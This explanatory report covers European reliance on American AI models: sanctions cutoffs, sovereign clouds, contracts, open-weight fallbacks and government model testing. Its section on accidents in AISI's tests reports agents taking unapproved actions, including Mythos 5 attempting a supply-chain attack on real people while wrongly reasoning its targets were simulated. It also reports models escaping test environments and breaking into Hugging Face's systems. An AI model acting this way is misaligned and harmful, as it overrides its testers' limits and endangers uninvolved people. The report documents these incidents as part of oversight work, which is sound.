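The effects of losing updates build slowly, except where the American company runs the service itself. A model without updates summarises as well as before, but its knowledge of medicines and guidelines goes out of date. After a year, the network could probably still trust it to shorten a note but should not ask it which treatment is recommended. Security flaws accumulate faster, and they are more dangerous on a connected cloud than on machines with no outside network.

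A hospital that loses its patient records may have to cancel operations, which is more serious than the doctors' time it would lose without its summariser. Nayara lost access to its own data, and so did the trustees of Amsterdam Trade Bank. If the network keeps its records with the company that supplies its model, a sanctions order could cut off both at once. The network should keep a current copy of the records with another supplier that has no American parent.

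### What sovereign clouds add

American cloud companies sell several products meant to make a cutoff less likely. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is moving from staff who live in the EU to staff who are EU citizens. This helps if the US government forbids Americans to provide support, because European engineers can keep working on the machines. It would not have helped with Fable 5, because the June order barred foreign nationals, including European engineers, from the model.

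A hospital should therefore ask how long the European cloud has run while disconnected from its parent company, and which services failed during that time. A cloud can have its own managers and still depend on the parent for a login service or a security update, and only a test would reveal that dependence before a real cutoff.

Milward also told the Business and Trade Committee that Microsoft would defend its government customers in American courts "all the way to the extreme end". A court could eventually overturn an unlawful order, but Microsoft would normally have to obey it in the meantime unless a judge suspended it first. In June, that would have required getting a judge to act within about 90 minutes on a Friday evening.

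The copy of Microsoft's code in Switzerland is there in case Microsoft loses in court. European partners could then use it to keep services running, but they would first need computers to run it on and engineers who understand it. The hospital's model may come from another developer, in which case the copy would not include the model's weights.

The copy's legal position is also uncertain. American software remains subject to American export rules even in Switzerland, so handing it to a partner could require a licence. If the handover waits until an order arrives, the order might forbid it. The partner would be much safer if it already had a working copy and had practised using it.

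Milward also mentioned Azure Local, which can run disconnected "over a period of time for certain types of workload". That is useful for a hospital if its model is one of those workloads and the period is longer than the cutoff. Google's air-gapped cloud is designed to work with no outside connection at all, so it gives the best protection of these products against a sudden shutdown. The hospital should still confirm that the model itself also runs offline and find out when the licence keys expire.

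Chavez concludes that none of these products can stop a cutoff, but that they can slow it down, make it harder to hide and give a partner grounds to challenge it. He may underestimate the isolated machines, which would keep working unless someone in the host state decided to turn them off. His judgement seems right for the connected products, although a delay of a few weeks would have outlasted the June order.

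### Contracts and the right to leave

*Who pulls the plug* (2026), which the British law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote two days after the June order, says that most contracts with AI companies contain broad provisions letting the provider suspend a service to comply with regulation. It advises customers to find out what remedies they would have, if any. A hospital that loses a service under such a provision may be unable to claim damages.

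A contract cannot authorise a provider to break its home state's law, but it could limit how far the provider goes beyond what the law requires. It could require the provider to cut off only the people and services an order covers, to tell the customer which legal power the government used, and to keep records readable for as long as the law allows. In a case like Khan's, limiting the cutoff to those covered would help the other employees of the sanctioned person's institution. It would not have helped foreign users of Fable 5, because the order covered all of them.

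A customer that loses access to a model may still have prompts stored on the provider's servers. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to study attempts to get round its safeguards. A hospital that started using the model at launch could have lost access on 12 June with up to three days of patient notes still on the company's servers. Its contract should say who can retrieve or delete such data during a suspension.

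The EU's Data Act lets cloud customers switch providers on no more than two months' notice, after which the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move. That is fast enough for a hospital moving to get a better price, but one that suddenly loses its service needs to have copied its data earlier that day.

An AI service is also only partly portable. The hospital can take its notes, its instructions to the model and the examples it uses to check answers. If it paid to customise a closed model, it usually can't take the result, because the provider keeps the weights. It can reuse the training examples to customise another model, but that takes time and the new model may behave differently.

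Chavez thinks that portability and enforceable exit rights can reduce the risk of a provider changing its terms for its own reasons, but cannot protect a customer from a government order. However, a hospital network that has already used them to move its workload to a second supplier, as a drill, will move it faster under an order, provided that the order doesn't also cover the second supplier.

Mishcon de Reya expects regulators to ask organisations with a duty to keep essential services running, including those in health care, about their dependence on a single foreign AI provider. It also says organisations should know what would happen to critical work if a model disappeared at 48 hours' notice or less, as happened in June, when customers had far less than 48 hours.

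### Falling back on an open-weight model

An open-weight model is the only arrangement in the table that could, in theory, keep running under all three orders. Its value as a substitute depends on how far it trails the closed model it replaces. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this gap for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in summer 2026. It found that the best open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

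The testers measured the gap in months by finding an earlier closed model that performed about as well as the open one and comparing their release dates. They used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography. Some tasks were within reach of a technically minded beginner, while the hardest required an expert with ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task, with a limit on how much text it could process.

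GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, matched a closed model released five months before it.

The testers also ran the models on simulated company networks. One requires an attacker to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a weaker closed model of a similar age. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer such networks. The networks also lack active defenders, and a model with the necessary hacking skills may still stall because it can't plan over many steps.

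AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its setup for them. A larger uncertainty is that open models could be further behind than the results suggest. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps AISI had ever recorded. The results don't show how long open models would take to make the same jump.

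Later tests of Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open model, suggest that the jump is hard to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that tests by the British institute and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, put it well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. The tests were preliminary and used a small set of benchmarks, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. Ordinary customers can't buy those models with the safeguards off, so an open model might replace the product they lose better than the scores imply.

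None of this measures how well a model summarises a patient's history in French. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests. In an earlier report, AISI used outside data to estimate the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. That estimate is slightly more relevant but still not about medicine. The network could get much better evidence by running both models on a few hundred old cases and asking its doctors to compare the summaries without knowing which model wrote them.

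A lag of half a year may not matter much for that job. If a closed model satisfied the doctors last winter, an open one of similar quality should satisfy them now. A team searching the hospital's software for flaws has a stronger reason to want the newest model, because attackers may have it too.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with either Claude model. The hospital network would pay more to run its own machines, since it would need enough chips for its busiest hour and staff to maintain them, but it could share both with other hospitals. It would also have to check the model's safeguards itself, because the developer can't monitor or repair a copy running in Lyon.

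### Whether self-interest makes a broad cutoff unlikely

Milward told the British MPs they need not worry, because technology is one of America's greatest exports, Britain is an old ally, and cutting Britain off would hurt the American economy. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied that the White House had been "threatening to invade Greenland".

Milward has a commercial interest in the answer, but some evidence supports it. In September 2025 Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering sanctions on the whole International Criminal Court, which would have barred American companies from doing business with it. According to JusticeInfo, governments talking to Washington warned that this would hurt those companies. Months later the administration had still sanctioned only individuals. In 2026 it lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, but Anthropic had by then fixed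 the reported fault, so lost sales can't fully explain the decision.

The argument is much weaker for narrow cutoffs. Microsoft lost almost no revenue when one prosecutor moved to a Swiss email service. Any cost came later, when the court decided to replace Microsoft Office, and Microsoft bore it rather than the officials who had chosen the sanction. A single hospital network is also a small customer.

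A threat can lose American companies even less business. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed cutting off MBaer, a Swiss bank, from the American financial system. Chavez recounts that the next day the bank dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never completed the measure, and American companies lost very little business. The bank was already in trouble with its own regulator, so the threat may only have hastened its end.

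Self-interest also does not stop officials from ordering a broad cutoff in alarm, as they did in June with a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

A hospital director in Lyon can therefore consider it unlikely that the hospital will lose every American service at once, and very unlikely that it will be sanctioned itself. Losing one model for several weeks is much more plausible, since it has already happened. Preparing for that is also fairly cheap. The network needs a second model that its doctors have already tested, and staff who remember how to write the summaries themselves.

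## Whether allied governments can test models they do not control

A hospital can compare two models on old patient notes, but it has no good way to test whether either would help a criminal break into its network. It relies on government testers for that, and outside the United States those testers mostly have to examine American companies' models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets access by asking the developers. The EU's AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces the AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models, has been able to demand access since 2 August 2026.

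### What Britain gets by asking

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even the company heads, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He announced the institute that November, and leading developers agreed to let it test their models before release, though no law requires them to.

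In 2024 a committee of MPs raised concerns about reports that AISI had failed to get early access to some developers' models, according to Computer Weekly. The minister responsible, Narayan (2025), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025 and that it tests models before and after release.

In another answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government says that AISI's findings lead to "tangible changes" in models before they go on sale. Outsiders can't easily judge how large those changes are. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government gives no running commentary on such tests. A company could therefore refuse AISI early access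 without the public finding out.

Some of AISI's findings are useful even if no developer changes anything. It found Anthropic's Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. Wiggin's *cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses* describes the letter in which ministers passed this warning on to companies. AISI also found that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. A British bank that couldn't use Mythos still learned from its own government what kind of attack to prepare for.

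AISI has much less say over a launch. On 16 June, four days after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways round both models' safeguards before release, some of which could reportedly yield instructions for producing dangerous substances. The peer complained that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models beforehand, according to the exchange in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Skilled testers usually find some way round a model's safeguards, so their success doesn't prove that the launch was reckless. But if AISI had thought it was, it could have objected but not stopped the launch.

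In January, an MP asked what the government could do if AISI judged that a new model might help people build chemical or biological weapons. Narayan (2026) answered in *Artificial Intelligence* that Britain regulates AI at the point of use, through the laws for each sector. Those laws can keep a dangerous model out of a hospital, but they offer little protection against someone using one to make poison at home.

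### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on the Financial Times, says this had never happened before with an Anthropic model and that similar American organisations got access. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision also caused concern inside AISI. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised it with the prime minister in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

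Two days after Anthropic's launch, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested beforehand. The Cabinet Office cited that test as evidence that cooperation with the industry was continuing. Cooperation was continuing with OpenAI, but Anthropic, another American developer, denied the British testers access that same week.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The administration was already deciding which companies could use some new models, as *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described in July. The September request extended that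 control to an allied government's safety testers.

The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that the United States went first "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

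The claim about a standing policy is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra, unless American agencies had finished with that model before AISI received it. The security reason makes sense for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released only to American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September. The security reason makes less sense for these models, because keeping a model from British testers does nothing for American security once anyone abroad can buy it.

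The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request. According to Butcher, AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied privately. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was longer for Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos 5.1, because it had already been in use for nearly six weeks by 11 October. Nobody appears to have said whether AISI has tested it since.

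The reversal also gave AISI no new rights. Developers can now share models early without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times, but they can also refuse. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can't take its access for granted. They want it to do more work that doesn't depend on early access, such as researching verification and supporting British testing companies. Such work may also help AISI bargain, because testers in the United States already use Inspect, its free testing software.

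### Whether a British statute would help

Pressure for a legal right had been building before September. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research group, called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's defences, including the lack of such a power and of any power to halt a model's release. Narayan defends the voluntary system but hasn't ruled out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026).

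A statute would have given a company selling Opus 5.5 in Britain a British legal duty to weigh against what was only an American request. The committee says that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction, but Parliament could still make testing a condition of sale. That condition would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to British customers.

### The accident in AISI's own tests

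American officials who want to limit foreign testing could point to AISI's tests of hacking skills between 25 and 28 July. In 122 tests, agents built on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 actions that the testers had not approved, eWeek reports. In one case, Mythos 5 targeted real people who had no part in the test with an attempted supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. AISI found no resulting harm. Its public statement described "a shift in the risk landscape" and said it had changed its procedures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

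Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. When AISI detected the incident, it stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. It is now restricting internet access further, monitoring tests as they run and isolating the agents better.

Every additional tester adds some risk of this kind, particularly because testers often need a model with its safeguards reduced. But the developers had similar accidents on their own premises. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed in September that four of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured tests. Narayan says standard security practice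 and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented all the summer's incidents. The record therefore supports strict containment rules for every tester, at home or abroad, more than keeping the testing in one country.

After its accident, AISI's researchers rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran it again. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on grounds that didn't hold up, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently, which a developer testing only its own product would not have found out.

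### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are, and a foreign provider must appoint a representative there. It puts extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Companies generally have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra came later, so the 2027 deadline does not apply to them.

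The AI Office's powers work in stages, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Under Article 91, it can require documents such as technical descriptions, summaries of the training data and reports on the model. If these aren't enough, or if its panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must then give access through an interface or "other technical means", which can include source code. Under Article 93, the AI Office can require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or take it off the market. The provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

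A provider that blocks an evaluation faces a fine for refusing to cooperate, even if its model turns out to be harmless, as a lawyer at Sidley Austin explains in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Christoph puts the maximum fine for refusing information or access at 1 per cent of worldwide turnover, but Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets it at 3 per cent or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same as for other breaches.

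The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Stan reported in July that Britain's AISI has over a hundred technical experts, while the unit responsible at the AI Office had 36 staff. Christoph cites a study by Pour Demain, a European think tank, that recommends at least 160 by 2030. Unlike the EU, Britain has no legal right of access to models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mätzler writes that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions. The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser for model testing, but it does not appear to have ordered an evaluation under Article 92 so far. According to the law firm WSGR,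 the Office prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues and will use its formal powers if those dialogues fail.

### How ENISA came to test Mythos 5

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is testing American models. It received GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September, but access to Mythos took far longer. Anthropic announced the first version in April and agreed in principle in June to give ENISA access, but the Commission did not confirm until 10 September that testing of Mythos 5 had begun, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

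Meanwhile, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen to ask for access, and a parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing. The company declined, citing short notice. The June order then intervened, so Anthropic may have been ready to share the model well before it felt free to do so.

There is little evidence for The Next Web's claim that ENISA's testing is one of the first clear examples of the system the AI Act was meant to create. The powers to compel access belong to the Commission, not ENISA. The Commission hasn't said whether those powers influenced Anthropic, which had agreed in principle before they took effect. The threat of a formal demand may have hastened the handover in September, but OpenAI needed little persuading to share a model it was already selling.

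Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said exactly what ENISA received. The Commission named Mythos 5, which Anthropic had replaced with Mythos 5.1 nine days earlier, so ENISA was probably a version behind. It is also unclear whether the model's safeguards were on. If they were, they would limit what the agency could learn about the model's abilities.

So far, the legal right to test models has not led to earlier access than asking has. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and ENISA tested it afterwards. AISI began testing Mythos 5 before its June launch, three months before ENISA did. A legal right should matter more when a company refuses access, but no developer is known to have refused the AI Office yet.

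### Interface, weights, records and staff

Testers can have several kinds of access to a model, and each allows different findings. The last column of the table shows where American export rules could interfere.

| Access to | What testers can find out | What they may miss | American export rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interface | Whether the model can do a dangerous task and whether its safeguards hold under attack | Abilities they failed to draw out, and how the developer uses the model itself | Official opinions suggest this is not an export, but the June order covered it |
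| The weights | How the model behaves after retraining, and what happens inside it as it answers | What the developer saw during training | Sending a copy abroad is an export |
| Internal records | Failed tests, accidents and models kept for internal use | Anything nobody wrote down | Sending them is an export if they contain controlled technology |
| Staff | Why the developer made its choices and which records are worth requesting | What staff don't know or won't tell | Explaining controlled technology to a foreigner can be an export, even in conversation |

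Interfaces also differ in how much of a model's reasoning they show. AISI's researchers could explain the July attack because they read the reasoning Mythos 5 wrote before acting. Providers often show customers only a summary of such reasoning. A tester who saw only the model's actions would have known about the attack but not the poor excuse for it, and might have attributed it to a misunderstanding.

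Researchers with access to a model's weights can study the numbers inside it as it runs, for example to look for signs that it recognises a test and behaves better because of it. They don't necessarily need their own copy. A developer could let them work on its machines in San Francisco, which would reduce the risk of theft, but they would then have to trust equipment that the developer controls.

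Allied governments would need records to learn of an accident like OpenAI's before the company chose to announce it. Testers in London could not find out how GPT-6 Astra's predecessors behaved in OpenAI's own tests by questioning GPT-6 Astra. The committee of MPs similarly says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the disclosure of incidents.

The AI Office can also demand records more easily than other evidence, under Article 91. Article 92 mentions interfaces and source code (the programs used to train and run a model), but not the weights. The AI Office could argue that "other technical means" include the weights, but a provider would probably object. The Act gives the AI Office no express right to question a provider's employees or enter its premises, so it has to rely on voluntary meetings and whistleblowers.

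### When Brussels demands what Washington forbids

The worst conflict between European and American law would arise if the United States let a company sell a model in Europe but forbade it to give inspectors access. The June order did not create this conflict because it stopped Anthropic from selling Fable 5 to anyone in Europe, which left the AI Office with few users to protect. The September request created no legal conflict because a developer with a European duty could lawfully have ignored it, though with some political consequences.

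Suppose the AI Office evaluates an American model on sale in France and asks for its source code. The US Commerce Department then tells the developer by letter that it needs a licence to give the code to any foreign person, a term that includes foreign governments. The American claim would be much stronger than it was over chat sessions in June, because the export rules expressly cover releasing source code to a foreign person.

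If the developer handed over the code, it would break American law. Its officers live in the United States and could go to prison for a wilful violation, so few would take that risk to comply with a regulator in Brussels.

It could refuse the AI Office, but a company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion would then face a fine of up to €1.2 billion. The AI Act has no express exception for providers whose home state forbids them to comply. However, the Commission must keep its fines proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel them. A company would have a good case for a small fine if it could show that it had applied for an American licence and failed to get one, but not if it had never applied.

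The most likely outcome is a compromise. The developer might offer an interface with the safeguards turned off, the full text of the model's reasoning, and American employees to run tests that the AI Office designs. It might also suggest that the AI Office appoint American experts, who are not foreign persons, to read the code in San Francisco. Their report could contain controlled technology, so they might have to limit it to conclusions. The AI Office would learn whether the model is dangerous but would have to trust others about parts of the evidence. The AI Office could make such an offer binding under Article 93.

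If the talks failed, the AI Office could order the model off the European market, or the developer could leave voluntarily. Leaving would not cancel a fine for an earlier refusal. For the hospital in Lyon, the result would be much the same as in June, except that Brussels would have decided to remove its model.

### Models that never reach the European market

The developer could avoid most of this by not selling its best model in Europe. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is put on the market. The Next Web probably overstates the Commission's power when it writes that the Commission can demand to evaluate models before their release in the region. The AI Office also could not easily claim authority over Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic offered it only to American organisations.

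The AI Office might have an argument for examining Mythos 5. The AI Act regulates models, and Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with Fable 5, which Anthropic does sell in Europe. The Office could say that the underlying model is therefore on the European market and that the Office may examine it without Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could answer that those safeguards are part of what it sells. No court has decided the question, but the argument would let the Office examine the most capable models whenever a company sells a safer version of them to the public.

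A model that a developer keeps entirely to itself is even harder for allied governments to test. The Act's preamble exempts models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. This exemption would probably cover a company that used such a model to help build its next one.

### Tariffs as a limit on enforcement

The Commission also has to consider how the United States might retaliate. When the Commission fined Google a billion dollars in July under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs. Such tariffs would mainly hurt European exporters with no connection to AI. A German carmaker, for example, might reasonably object to losing American sales because an AI developer had withheld source code.

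The threat has not stopped enforcement altogether. The AI Office sent its first requests for information a few weeks later, and when the EU postponed some of the AI Act's rules, it left the powers over general-purpose models alone. But requests for documents draw little attention and place little burden on the company. A billion-euro fine or a ban on a popular model would be public and give the White House a much stronger reason to retaliate.

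The EU's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, its law on online content, gives some idea of the likely pace. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers in 2023, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. According to Christoph, none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but companies took the rules more seriously once they saw an investigation under way. In 2027, a developer deciding how much to show the AI Office will probably pay more attention to whether the Commission has ever fined anyone for refusing than to the 3 per cent ceiling on fines.
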